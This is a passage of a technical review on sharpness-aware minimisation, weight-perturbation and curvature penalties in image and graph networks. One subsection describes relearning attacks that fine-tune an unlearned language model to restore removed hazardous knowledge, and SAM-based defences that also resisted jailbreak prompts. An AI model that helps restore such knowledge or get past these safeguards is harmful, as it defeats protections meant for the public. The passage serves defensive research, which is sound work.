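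In the paper's title, "robust" means robust to wrong labels in the training data. Ju and colleagues' algorithm limits how far each layer's weights can move from their pretrained values and reweights the loss to correct for mislabelling. It has no Hessian term, but it reduced the Hessian measure more than sixfold compared with several other fine-tuning methods. On six image datasets with unreliable, automatically generated labels, it beat earlier methods by an average of 3.26 points.

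## Sharpness-aware minimisation and gradient penalties on the weights

Random noise on the weights samples the average rise in the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced, looks for a direction in which the loss rises steeply. Its goal is

min over w of max over ‖e‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + e),

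where L is the training loss, w the weights and e a change to them of length at most ρ, typically 0.05. This is adversarial training with the weights in place of the picture. SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single step, much as FGSM does. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights uphill by ρ·g/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again, on the same batch, at the moved weights.
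4. Return to the original weights and take an ordinary descent step with this second gradient.

Each update therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one, but no double backpropagation. For a single positive weight w with loss ½λw², the ordinary gradient is λw and SAM's is λ(w + ρ). The extra term, λρ, is proportional to the curvature λ.

Foret and colleagues trained ResNets on ImageNet for different numbers of passes through the data. The table gives the error on clean test pictures.

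| Network | Passes | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 22.9% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 22.3% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 400 | 22.3% | 20.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 20.3% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 400 | 20.9% | 18.4% |

SAM doubles the computation per pass, so a fair comparison gives ordinary training twice as many passes. On the ResNet-50, 100 passes of SAM were slightly worse than 200 ordinary ones, but 200 passes of SAM beat 400 ordinary ones by 0.9 points. SAM helps most in long runs, where ordinary training stops improving or overfits.

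The gains were larger when training labels were wrong. With 80% of CIFAR-10 labels randomly changed, a ResNet-32 reached 26.2% accuracy on clean test data with ordinary training and 77.9% with SAM. SAM also reduced sharpness. On a WideResNet without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian at the end of training was about 1 with SAM, compared with about 24 with ordinary training.

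### SAM as a gradient penalty

Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, spell out the link between SAM and a penalty on the weight gradient. Replacing the loss at the moved weights with its first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + ρg/‖g‖) ≈ L(w) + ρ·gᵀg/‖g‖ = L(w) + ρ‖g‖.

To first order, SAM minimises the ordinary loss plus ρ times the length of the weight gradient g. The gradient of that penalty is ρHg/‖g‖, where H is now the weight Hessian. SAM's second gradient is about equal to its first plus this vector, so SAM does not need to compute the vector separately.

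SAM's update leaves out the term that arises because the uphill step depends on the weights. The omission matters little for small ρ, because the term contains the part of the gradient perpendicular to g, which is zero to first order. When Foret and colleagues restored the term on a small WideResNet, test error went up.

The approximation breaks down close to a minimum. For the single weight above, SAM's objective is

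½λ(w + ρ)² = ½λw² + λρw + ½λρ².

The gradient penalty keeps the first two terms and drops the third. With λ = 10, ρ = 0.05 and w = 0.01, the penalty is 0.005 and the dropped term is 0.0125. At w = 0 the penalty is zero however sharp the minimum is, and only the dropped term depends on the curvature. A gradient penalty can favour flat minima only because random batches keep moving the weights away from the minimum, where the gradients are larger if the minimum is sharp.

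Wen and colleagues obtained a stronger result for the full objective. As summarised in *A Universal Class of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms* (Tahmasebi, Soleymani and colleagues, 2024), minimising the worst-case loss leads to minima where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is small, while minimising the average loss over random directions leads to minima where its trace is small. The practical algorithm steps along the gradient, which may not point along the top eigenvector, so *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Luo, Truong and colleagues, 2024) introduces Eigen-SAM, a variant that turns the step towards that eigenvector.

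SAM probably does not work by solving its stated problem well. Foret and colleagues compared one uphill step with five on CIFAR-10. Judging by their end-of-training figures, one step raised the training error on a batch by about 0.17 percentage points and five steps by 2.26, so the single step missed most of the possible increase, yet test error was 2.77% in both cases. They also found that SAM generalises better when each uphill step uses only a small part of the batch, even though their theory concerns the loss over the whole training set.

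That theory gives an upper bound on the loss on unseen data, which is the worst training loss at nearby weights plus a term of roughly √(k·log(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²)/n), for k weights and n training pictures. A ResNet-50 has about 20 weights for every ImageNet picture, so this term exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate, unless the weights are almost zero. The bound motivated SAM but can't explain its gains.

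### The neglected part of the Hessian

SAM and gradient penalties perform differently in many networks, so SAM is not just a gradient penalty. Dauphin and colleagues trace the difference to a part of the Hessian that most analyses drop. The Gauss–Newton split from the section on exact penalties also applies when all derivatives are taken with respect to the weights. Its second term, Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)·∇²zₖ, depends on the curvature of the logits, and Dauphin and colleagues call it the nonlinear modelling error (NME). The usual justification for ignoring it is that it vanishes when the network fits its labels perfectly.

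The Gauss–Newton term treats the logits as changing linearly with the weights. It includes no effect from changing a hidden unit's weights when that unit is switched off on a given picture. The NME contains the activation's second derivative σ″, so it can reflect that a small change would switch the unit on. Software computes σ″ as zero for ReLU, and every diagonal entry of the NME is also zero in a simple network of linear layers and ReLUs.

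Dauphin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with the penalty ρ‖g‖. Without the penalty, the ResNet-50 reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet with either ReLU or GELU. As ρ rose to 0.1, accuracy went up with GELU and down with ReLU. SAM worked with both activations and did about as well as the penalty with GELU.

Two modified activations make it fairly clear that the second derivative explains why GELU did better than ReLU under the penalty. The "augmented ReLU" has the same outputs and slopes as ReLU, but software computes its second derivative as a smooth bump around an input of zero, instead of as zero everywhere. The "diminished GELU" has the same outputs and slopes as GELU, but software treats its second derivative as zero. Under the penalty, the augmented ReLU nearly matched GELU, and the diminished GELU did as badly as ReLU.

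The sharpness of the activation also matters. β-GELU, which is z·Φ(βz), approaches ReLU as β grows. Its slope rises by 1 in total for any β, over a range about 1/β wide. At large β, few units therefore have inputs close enough to zero to contribute to the second derivative, and those few contribute a lot. Accuracy with the penalty fell as β increased, while accuracy without it stayed the same.

The likely cause is that the computed derivative leaves out the jumps in the penalty when units switch on or off, which also made Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' input-gradient penalty fail on a ReLU network. SAM compares gradients at two points a finite distance apart, as CURE does for images, so it includes the effect of any unit that switches between them.

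### Why weight noise can fail too

Noise on the weights penalises the trace of the whole Hessian, including the NME. To find out whether that is harmful, Dauphin and colleagues compared three methods: plain weight noise, a direct penalty on the Hessian trace using the Hutchinson method, and a penalty on the Gauss–Newton trace alone. They estimated the last from the identity

tr(Gauss–Newton) = average of ‖∇ℓ(ŷ)‖²,

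where ŷ is a label drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. The successful curvature penalty in this experiment is therefore another gradient penalty, computed with labels that the network guesses.

The Gauss–Newton penalty raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. Noise and the full trace penalty gave little improvement. Since those two behaved alike, the higher-order effects of noise probably don't explain why it helped so little. Dauphin and colleagues conclude that the NME is useful in the update but that including it in the loss, where training will shrink it, is harmful.

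The conclusion is less certain for ReLU networks. If the diagonal of the NME is zero, the full trace equals the Gauss–Newton trace, so penalising either should have the same effect. Batch normalisation complicates this because it also curves the logits, but part of any gap between the two penalties in ReLU networks may come from the noisier estimate of the full trace. Using two random vectors instead of one made no difference, though two is still very few.

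In the previous section's experiments, by contrast, noise and trace penalties helped. The gains from noise stability optimisation don't conflict with these results, because it cancels the first-order fluctuations and was tested mostly on fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' trace penalty is harder to reconcile with them. It raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.61% to 80.31%, but much of that gain may reflect a weak baseline, since Foret and colleagues got 81.2% from the same architecture with ordinary training and 83.5% with SAM.

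### Penalising weight curvature directly

If flatness is what makes SAM work, a direct penalty on weight curvature ought to do the same job or a better one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *HERO*, combined the two. They took CURE's penalty, moved it from the picture to the weights, and added it to SAM:

‖∇L(w + hz) − ∇L(w)‖²,

where z follows the gradient and is scaled separately for each layer. Their argument is CURE's theorem applied to weights. Even if the gradient is zero, a change of length √(2c/ν) can raise a quadratic loss by c when the largest eigenvalue is ν, so a gradient penalty alone leaves sharp minima exposed.

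HERO raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, by 2.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.78 points on CIFAR-100. After the weights were rounded to four or five bits, a perturbation that occurs on real devices, the gain exceeded 10 points in some networks. These gains are over ordinary training, so they include whatever SAM contributes.

It is also unclear whether HERO reduces curvature. To save computation, the algorithm treats ∇L(w) as a constant when it differentiates the penalty. On a quadratic loss, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so no update can lower it. HERO still adds a nonzero term, 2hH²z, which shrinks the gradient, most strongly along directions of high curvature. HERO may therefore be closer to a weighted gradient penalty than its derivation suggests.

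Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tested whether curvature penalties alone could reproduce SAM. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and averaged validation accuracy over the last 50 of 250 passes and three random seeds. Their penalties cover only the classifier head, the final layer, which turns features into logits. With W for that layer's weights and H_W for its Hessian, they are

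‖W‖²·tr(H_W) and ‖W‖²·λmax(H_W).

The better of the two penalties, based on the largest eigenvalue, reached 78.60%, compared with 78.08% for ordinary training and 80.47% for SAM. Its gain over ordinary training was about a fifth of SAM's.

This is weak evidence against curvature as the explanation, because Han and colleagues tried few settings and penalised only the head, which may be the wrong part of the network to penalise. In another experiment, they trained with noisy perturbations modelled on recorded SAM steps. Perturbing only the head gave about 76%, while perturbing only the convolutional blocks gave between 80% and 81%, which suggests that the head is the wrong part. A penalty on the whole Hessian would be a better test.

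Their experiments with random directions are more revealing. All the runs below used the same weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero.

| Training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| SAM | 100.0% | 80.5% |
| SAM with a random direction of the same length | 99.0% | 76.5% |
| Gaussian weight noise | 88.3% | 81.6% |

Replacing SAM's uphill direction with a random one removed the whole benefit. This is expected in a network with about 11 million weights, because a random step of length 0.09 changes each weight by only about 0.00003 and moves the weights very little along the few directions in which the loss curves strongly.

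Gaussian noise beat SAM by about a point, but its standard deviation of 0.0625 per weight gives it a typical length of about 209, more than two thousand times that of SAM's step. Unlike SAM, it also prevented the network from fitting its training data. Han and colleagues chose the noise level from a sweep of 60 settings, which favours the noise in this comparison. The result still shows that two procedures can generalise about equally well while fitting the training data very differently, which makes it less likely that a single measure of sharpness explains both.

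### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that sharpness isn't a property of the function a network computes. Tahmasebi and colleagues give a small example, the loss (ab − 1)² with weights a and b. The network's output is the product ab, so every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss. The trace of the Hessian at such a point is 2(a² + b²), which equals 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both networks compute the same function. In a ReLU network, rescaling the weights in a similar way can make any minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing any predictions.

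Low sharpness is therefore not necessary for good generalisation. SAM could also reduce sharpness without changing the network's output, for example by moving the weights from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), which cuts the trace fiftyfold.

One reply is that training never reaches most of these rescaled copies. With small steps, gradient descent on this loss keeps a² − b² almost constant, so it won't move from a balanced solution to an unbalanced one. Sharpness might still separate good solutions from bad ones among those that training reaches. But because a² − b² barely changes, the final sharpness depends partly on the scale of the starting weights.

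Another reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten divides its second derivatives by 100 and multiplies its squared norm by 100, so their product stays the same. In the example, a² times the second derivative with respect to a is 2 at every solution. Petzka and colleagues based their 2021 relative flatness measure on this idea, and Han and colleagues' two penalties are simplified versions of it. Adaptive forms of SAM apply a similar correction to the size of the uphill step.

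The determinant of the Hessian, which Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest as a correction, doesn't change under rescaling, but in their own example it is zero at every solution and so can't distinguish between them. Their refinement, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues, equals the trace in that example and changes with the scale again.

The evidence on whether sharpness predicts generalisation is mixed. Foret and colleagues cite a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues (2019), in which a sharpness measure had the highest correlation with generalisation of 40 candidates. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) later tested measures that correct for rescaling, in networks including modern transformers, and found that they correlated poorly with generalisation. The measures correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases sharper networks did better on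 data from a different distribution. Wen and colleagues also proved that in some settings the flattest solutions generalise badly and SAM does too.

Relative flatness has a further weakness, which earlier sections met in input penalties. For the classifier head, Han and colleagues' trace is

tr(H_W) = average over pictures of [Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)]·‖φ‖²,

where φ is the list of features entering the head. Multiplying W by ten multiplies ‖W‖² by 100, but where the network is confident it shrinks pₖ(1 − pₖ) far more, as in the earlier example of the exact input Hessian. The corrected measure collapses even though no prediction has changed. It is immune to rescaling that leaves the logits alone, but a network can still lower it by becoming overconfident. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, report a related problem in language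 models, where SAM often hurt accuracy because it reduced sharpness mainly by altering the logits.

### From flat weights to altered pictures

Some protection against adversarial inputs does follow from flat weights, and the final layer shows how. Its logits are Wφ. If an attacker changes the features from φ to φ + Δφ, the logits change by WΔφ. The weight change

ΔW = WΔφ·φᵀ/‖φ‖²

has exactly the same effect on the original features. Its length is at most ‖W‖·‖Δφ‖/‖φ‖. For a quadratic loss, the part of the rise due to curvature is therefore at most

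½·‖W‖²·λmax(H_W)·(‖Δφ‖/‖φ‖)²,

where H_W is the Hessian for that one picture. The first factors are the corrected sharpness again, so a head that is flat in this relative sense tolerates small relative changes in its features.

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derive a closed formula for relative flatness in the penultimate layer and use it to bound how much the loss can vary as the input changes. They conclude that flatness guarantees robustness locally but not globally.

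The local guarantee does not ensure real robustness, for three reasons. Individual images can have high curvature even when the average over the training set is low. The earlier layers may turn a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features, and flatness of the final layer does not prevent this. The loss also may not stay close to its quadratic approximation once the attacker changes the image by more than a tiny amount.

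The last gap is worse when the network is confident. With two classes, the curvature of the cross-entropy is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. The curvature is the same at p = 0.99 and p = 0.01, and about 25 times as large at p = 0.5. An attack that pushes a picture from one class to the other should therefore cross a sharp region and end in a flat one, where the network is confidently wrong.

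In *The Uncanny Valley*, a forerunner to the 2026 study, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024) found that the loss surface around a picture first became sharper as they attacked it. After the predicted label flipped, continuing the attack led into a flat region where the label stayed wrong. The 2026 study also finds adversarial examples in flat regions where the model is confidently wrong. Flatness at a point therefore shows only that the prediction there is stable, and an attack may have produced that prediction.

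SAM seems to provide a little robustness without adversarial training. Wei and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained with SAM alone resisted attacks better than ordinarily trained ones and lost no clean accuracy. They describe SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training under certain requirements, and attribute the difference between the two methods to the strength of the perturbation. SAM's changes to the weights are equivalent to weak changes in the features, so it can be expected to protect against weak attacks at most. The LCNN experiments are consistent with this, since even a direct fourfold cut in normalised input curvature raised accuracy under attack by only about two points.

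The link to attributions is somewhat better supported. Mehrpanah and colleagues include SAM among the methods that make attribution maps more stable by flattening the weights. They say such explicit methods are slower by a factor of about four, although SAM's second gradient alone would explain only a factor of two.

### Flattening the weights during adversarial training

Flat weights have a clearer use in adversarial training, which has its own kind of overfitting. In a long run, the loss on attacked training pictures keeps falling while the loss on attacked test pictures starts to rise. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) studied how the loss on adversarial examples responds to changes in the weights. They found that this loss became sharper as overfitting set in, and that methods that produced more robust networks tended to end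 in flatter regions.

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2020, acts on this by perturbing the picture and the weights together:

min over w of max over v of the average over pictures of [ max over δ of ℓ(w + v, x + δ) ].

Here δ is the usual perturbation of each picture, and v is a shared perturbation of the weights, limited in each layer relative to the size of that layer's weights. The algorithm first attacks the pictures, then moves the weights one step in the direction that increases the loss on the attacked pictures, and finally computes the gradient for the update. This is essentially SAM applied to the robust loss. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about 12 gradients instead of 11, so the extra computation is small.

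The benefit holds up under a strong attack. For a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, RobustBench shows that adding adversarial weight perturbation to TRADES raises robust accuracy from 53.08% to 56.17% and clean accuracy from 84.92% to 85.36%. The gain of about three points in robust accuracy is larger than many input-curvature methods achieved over adversarial training. Flat weights need not protect images by themselves, because the adversarial examples provide robustness on the training set and the flatter weights help it generalise to new images.

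### When the attacker changes the weights

One setting where the worst-case change to the weights is a real threat is unlearning. Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained language model, such as information useful for building weapons. A relearning attack restores that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on a few of the removed examples. This fine-tuning is a small, deliberately chosen change to the weights, which is what SAM trains against.

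Fan and colleagues (2025) added SAM to existing unlearning methods on this reasoning, with the uphill step aimed at undoing the forgetting. They also tried other ways of smoothing the loss with respect to the weights: a gradient-norm penalty, a curvature penalty like CURE's, random noise on the weights, and averaging the weights over training. SAM and the other methods consistently made the removed knowledge harder to restore on two benchmarks, WMDP (hazardous knowledge) and MUSE (books and news).

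The smoothed models also resisted jailbreaking prompts better, although those attacks change the input, not the weights. This fits the local link between input and weight perturbations. It doesn't establish robustness to prompts in general, because the attacks tried to recover knowledge that the model had been trained to forget.

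## Curvature penalties and their substitutes in graph neural networks

Most of the networks discussed so far classify images, but a graph neural network works on nodes joined by edges. In Cora, a standard benchmark dataset, the nodes are scientific papers, each node's features describe the words in the paper, and the edges are citations. The network predicts a paper's topic from its own features and those of nearby papers in the graph.

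It does this by message passing. One step of the simplest common design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is

H′ = σ(ÂHW), with Â = D^(−1/2)(A + I)D^(−1/2).

H has one row of features per node, W holds the weights and σ is the activation function. A has a 1 for every pair of nodes that share an edge and a 0 for every other pair. Adding the identity matrix I lets each node keep its own features, and D holds each node's number of neighbours plus one. Suppose node b has neighbours a and c, which have no other neighbours, and a, b and c have features 3, 0 and 6. Then b receives 3/√6 + 0/3 + 6/√6 = 3.67, which the network multiplies by a weight and passes through σ. After a second step, a's features also depend on c's, although no edge joins the two nodes.

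### Features, edges and two meanings of curvature

Features can vary continuously, as pixel values do, but an edge either exists or does not. To take a derivative with respect to an edge, researchers use a relaxation that lets its entry in the adjacency matrix A take any value between 0 and 1. For example, *Discrete Curvature Graph Information Bottleneck* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaces each on-off choice with a continuous random variable that moves closer to 0 or 1 as a temperature setting falls.

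The relaxed loss describes a real graph only when every edge strength is 0 or 1. If an edge of strength a changes the loss by 3a − 3a², the slope at zero is 3, but adding the whole edge leaves the loss unchanged. The slope can also be too low, as when the change is a², which has zero slope at zero although adding the edge raises the loss by 1. An attacker can change an image in steps small enough for the gradient to be accurate, but adding or removing an edge always changes its strength by 1, so the curvature term can matter as much as the slope.

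Gradient attacks on edges are unreliable. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024), an undefended GCN kept 67.8% accuracy on the citation network CiteSeer when PGD could change 10% of the edges, but only 64.1% against DICE, which removes edges within classes and adds edges between them without using gradients. DICE was the stronger attack on two of the four datasets. For image classifiers, a stronger result from a gradient-free attack would suggest gradient masking, but this GCN had no defence that could mask gradients.

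In a two-layer network, altering one node's features affects every node up to two edges away. Adding an edge changes the neighbour counts of the two nodes it joins, which rescales the messages they send and receive. An attacker can make either change at test time (evasion) or before training (poisoning).

In research on graphs, "curvature" can also mean the Ricci curvature of an edge, a property of the graph itself that can be computed without a neural network or a loss. This measure, which Fu and colleagues optimise, compares the neighbourhoods at the edge's two ends. It tends to be positive inside a tightly connected cluster and negative on a bridge between clusters.

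### Weight perturbation on graph networks

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Improves Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Bojchevski and Huang (2022) adapted adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) to graph neural networks. Like SAM, AWP moves the weights in a direction that increases the loss before computing the gradient. Wu et al. limited the move in each layer to ρ times the norm of that layer's weights.

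Training failed when ρ was large. On a toy graph of 200 nodes in two easily separated classes, a two-layer GCN reached 97% accuracy at ρ = 0.5 but about 50%, no better than guessing, at ρ = 2.5. Wu and colleagues argue that the perturbation can multiply the norm of each layer's weights by up to 1 + ρ, which inflates the logits until the softmax saturates and the gradient vanishes. This explanation is probably incomplete, because the gradient of the cross-entropy does not vanish when a network is confidently wrong, and the failed networks gave scores near zero, which looks more like uncertainty than overconfidence. When ρ is 1 or more, the perturbation is also large enough to cancel a layer's weights entirely, which would leave the network uncertain and with little gradient.

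Their remedy, weighted truncated AWP (WT-AWP), minimises

λ·L(θ + δ) + (1 − λ)·L(θ),

where the perturbation δ changes only the first layer. The second term supplies a usable gradient even if the first fails. The table gives clean accuracy on Cora, where ordinary training reached 84.14%. The third row uses λ = 0.5 and the last λ = 0.7.

| Method | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
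| AWP | 84.23% | 41.19% | 29.18% | 29.18% |
| First layer only | 84.23% | 82.45% | 60.29% | 29.19% |
| Weighted only | 84.20% | 84.63% | 84.32% | 83.62% |
| WT-AWP | 84.15% | 85.00% | 85.16% | 84.66% |

Weighting matters more than restricting the perturbation to one layer. Small perturbations are safe with every version but bring almost no gain. Using five steps instead of one to find the perturbation did not help either. Each update takes two gradients, as in SAM, although Wu and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible. The gradient of L(θ) requires no further computation because the algorithm already needs it to find δ.

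They also tested whether flatter weights make the loss less sensitive to the input. For each of Cora and Citeseer, they trained ten pairs of GCNs, with and without WT-AWP, from the same starting weights. They measured the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and the relaxed edges, averaged over 100 noisy copies of the graph. In 37 of the 40 comparisons, the WT-AWP network had a smaller gradient and higher accuracy.

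A possible explanation lies in the first layer, where the input to the activation is ÂXW and X holds the features. Changing W, X or Â alters this product, so training against changes in W may give some protection against changes in the other two. The protection is indirect because a change to W affects every node in the same way, while an attacker can choose a different change for each node. The experiment also measured slopes rather than curvature, so it does not show that the loss has lower curvature with respect to the graph.

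The gains under attack were small. Metattack, a poisoning attack, differentiates through training to choose which edges to change. The table gives accuracy after Metattack changed 5% of the edges and after a PGD evasion attack with a 10% budget. Polblogs is a network of political blogs.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Metattack, 5% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Ordinary | 83.73% | 78.61% | 77.17% |
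| Cora | WT-AWP | 84.66% | 79.05% | 77.87% |
| Citeseer | Ordinary | 73.03% | 69.20% | 68.49% |
| Citeseer | WT-AWP | 74.01% | 70.50% | 68.96% |
| Polblogs | Ordinary | 95.06% | 79.74% | 72.90% |
| Polblogs | WT-AWP | 95.20% | 80.72% | 75.11% |

WT-AWP was more accurate in every column, but on Cora and Citeseer it already had much of its advantage under attack on the clean graph. On Cora, Metattack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 5.1 points and the WT-AWP network's by 5.6. Polblogs gives better evidence of added robustness, since WT-AWP's lead grew from 0.1 points on the clean graph to 2.2 under PGD. These comparisons are approximate because Wu and colleagues used different values of λ and ρ across experiments.

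On Polblogs, GCN-SVD, a defence designed for graphs, helped far more than WT-AWP. It replaces the adjacency matrix A with a low-rank approximation, which filters out many of the attacker's edges. GCN-SVD raised accuracy under Metattack from 79.74% to 91.76%, and adding WT-AWP raised it to 92.28%. So WT-AWP looks more useful as an addition to such defences than as a replacement.

The best evidence that some of the robustness is real comes from a form of randomised smoothing for graphs, whose guarantees do not depend on gradients. On Cora, WT-AWP raised certified accuracy against feature changes at every radius, but did only about as well as ordinary training against edge changes.

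### Hessian-based bounds for graphs

*Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies accuracy on unseen graphs that have not been attacked. It extends the Hessian-based bound that most of the same team had derived for fine-tuning. The networks it covers classify whole graphs, such as molecules, by averaging the node features after the last message-passing step.

The proof has two stages. The first uses the link between random weight noise and the Hessian trace to bound the gap between expected loss and training loss by roughly

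Σᵢ √(B·tr(Hᵢ)·bᵢ² / N),

where B is the largest possible loss, Hᵢ is the Hessian for the weights of layer i, bᵢ is a limit on the length of those weights and N is the number of training graphs. The trace takes its largest value over all graphs that could occur, so the training set alone does not determine it.

The second stage uses the graph to bound the trace. For a network with l layers, the bound grows with ‖P‖^(l−1), where P is the message-passing matrix and ‖P‖ is the most it can stretch a vector. Earlier bounds used the maximum degree d, the largest number of neighbours any node has, in place of ‖P‖. When each node sums its neighbours' messages, P is the adjacency matrix. For a star with one centre and 100 outer nodes, d is then 100 but ‖P‖ is only 10, so the graph's contribution to the bound for a three-layer network falls from 10,000 to 100. With the GCN's normalisation, this contribution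 is at most 1.

Ju and colleagues also constructed a case in which the gap grows with ‖P‖^(l−1), so no general bound can grow more slowly with this quantity. But they acknowledge that the explicit bound is too large to be informative for deep networks. Inserting the measured Hessian trace works better, giving values that match the scale of the observed gaps in their plots. Both the values and the gaps grow less than proportionally with depth. Like the fine-tuning bound, this bound does not cover ReLU networks.

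They then used the idea to fine-tune a pretrained five-layer network on five molecule datasets. Their algorithm, an early form of noise stability optimisation, uses ten pairs of perturbations, so each update averages 20 gradients. The scores are ROC-AUC, the chance that the network ranks a molecule with the target property above one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Molecules | Early stopping | Best rival | Weight noise |
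|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDER | 1,427 | 61.06% | 64.36% | 65.13% |
| ClinTox | 1,478 | 68.25% | 78.78% | 80.18% |
| BACE | 1,513 | 82.86% | 84.65% | 85.07% |
| BBBP | 2,039 | 67.80% | 70.37% | 71.22% |
| Tox21 | 7,831 | 77.52% | 78.62% | 79.31% |

Weight noise performed best on every dataset, by 0.8 points on average. It was compared with simpler regularisers such as dropout and weight averaging, but not with SAM. Subtracting each noise vector as well as adding it contributed about one point, so the method might have had no lead without this step. On BACE, both the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the weight Hessian fell during fine-tuning, as intended. Each update requires 20 gradients, which is a lot of computation for a gain of this size.

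### Perturbing weights and features together

Xue, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *CAP* (a different team from the one behind GUARD), combined weight perturbation with adversarial training on the features. Their ideal objective searches for the worst weight change and the worst feature change at once. This search is too large to be practical, so CAP alternates between the two:

1. Train normally for a set number of passes through the data.
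2. Then, in each block of F passes, perturb the weights in all but one pass.
3. In the remaining pass, perturb the features.

Finding each perturbation takes three PGD steps, so an update in the second phase needs about four gradients. Feature perturbations are less frequent because they can harm clean accuracy. FLAG, an earlier method that perturbs the features in every pass, did worse than ordinary training in three of 12 combinations of dataset and network. Across all 12, the average gain over ordinary training was 0.4 points for FLAG and 0.9 for CAP.

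On Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, a GCN reached 88.14% accuracy with ordinary training, 89.00% with weight perturbation alone, 89.35% with feature perturbation alone and 89.70% with both. Using both perturbations therefore seems to work better than using either alone, though the differences are close to the variation between runs. Starting perturbation too early or too late also lowered accuracy. In training runs of 500 passes, accuracy was 90.55% when perturbation began after 100 ordinary passes, compared with 89.45% when it began immediately and 89.40% when it began after 400.

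Xue and colleagues plotted the loss as they moved the weights or features in random directions, and CAP gave the flattest curves for both. Random directions can miss the few in which the loss curves most sharply. Their test of "adversarial attacks" has the same weakness, because it only adds Gaussian noise to the features. FLAG withstood this noise better than CAP, and CAP withstood it better than ordinary training. The study therefore provides evidence about generalisation and tolerance of random noise, but it did not test robustness to real adversarial attacks.

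### Skipping message passing to save time

Message passing accounts for most of the training time in many graph networks. Removing it leaves an ordinary network that uses the same weights to classify each node from its own features. *Fast Graph Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Enhancing and Accelerating Few-Shot Node Classification* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same amount of training for Meta-GCN on ogbn-arXiv, a large citation network, took 41.09 seconds with message passing and 1.02 seconds without it.

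Their method, FGSAM, uses this to avoid one of SAM's two slow gradients:

1. Compute the gradient with message passing and move the weights uphill along it.
2. Compute the gradient at the moved weights without message passing.
3. Add a multiple of the first gradient, which carries information about the edges, and update the original weights.

A faster version, FGSAM+, performs the full procedure only once every k updates. At those updates, it stores the part of SAM's gradient that is perpendicular to the ordinary gradient, and a similar part that carries the graph information. The perpendicular part changes slowly during training. At the other updates, FGSAM+ adds the stored parts to a fresh gradient computed without message passing. The average update then takes 1/k gradients with message passing and 1 + 1/k gradients without it. For k = 2, the predicted time in the Meta-GCN example is 22.1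 seconds, and the measured average on that dataset was 22.11.

The main task was few-shot classification, in which a network must recognise each new class from three or five labelled nodes. The table shows averages over six settings for GPN, a few-shot method. All versions use message passing at test time.

| Training | Accuracy | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Adam) | 59.21% | 4.27 |
| SAM | 60.96% | 8.77 |
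| LookSAM, which also reuses gradients | 62.16% | 6.79 |
| FGSAM | 63.54% | 4.98 |
| FGSAM+ | 63.35% | 3.00 |
| Ordinary, without message passing | 57.03% | 0.41 |
| SAM, without message passing | 59.17% | 0.79 |

FGSAM+ was faster than ordinary training and four points more accurate. SAM without any message passing in training matched the ordinary network's accuracy in less than a fifth of the time. The time saved depends on how much of a model consists of message passing. On TENT, a few-shot model with many other components, FGSAM+ took longer than ordinary training.

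FGSAM beats SAM even though it leaves out part of the network, which is odd. Luo and colleagues suggest that using different models for the perturbation and the update keeps the perturbation from overpowering training, and they show that FGSAM+ still converges at values of ρ where SAM has difficulty. A simpler explanation is that step 3 adds the gradient at the unmoved weights, much like the weighting that fixed the same problem in AWP. A version of SAM with that term added would be a fairer comparison.

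These results too concern generalisation. The only robustness tests added random noise to the features and random edges to the graph.

### Distribution shift and federated training

Two recent studies apply sharpness to graphs that differ from the training data. Qiu, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, examine test graphs that closely resemble training graphs but get a different label from the network. They estimate the distance to a changed prediction as

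r ≈ m / ‖∇m‖,

where m is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. During ordinary training, this radius shrank while test accuracy peaked and then fell.

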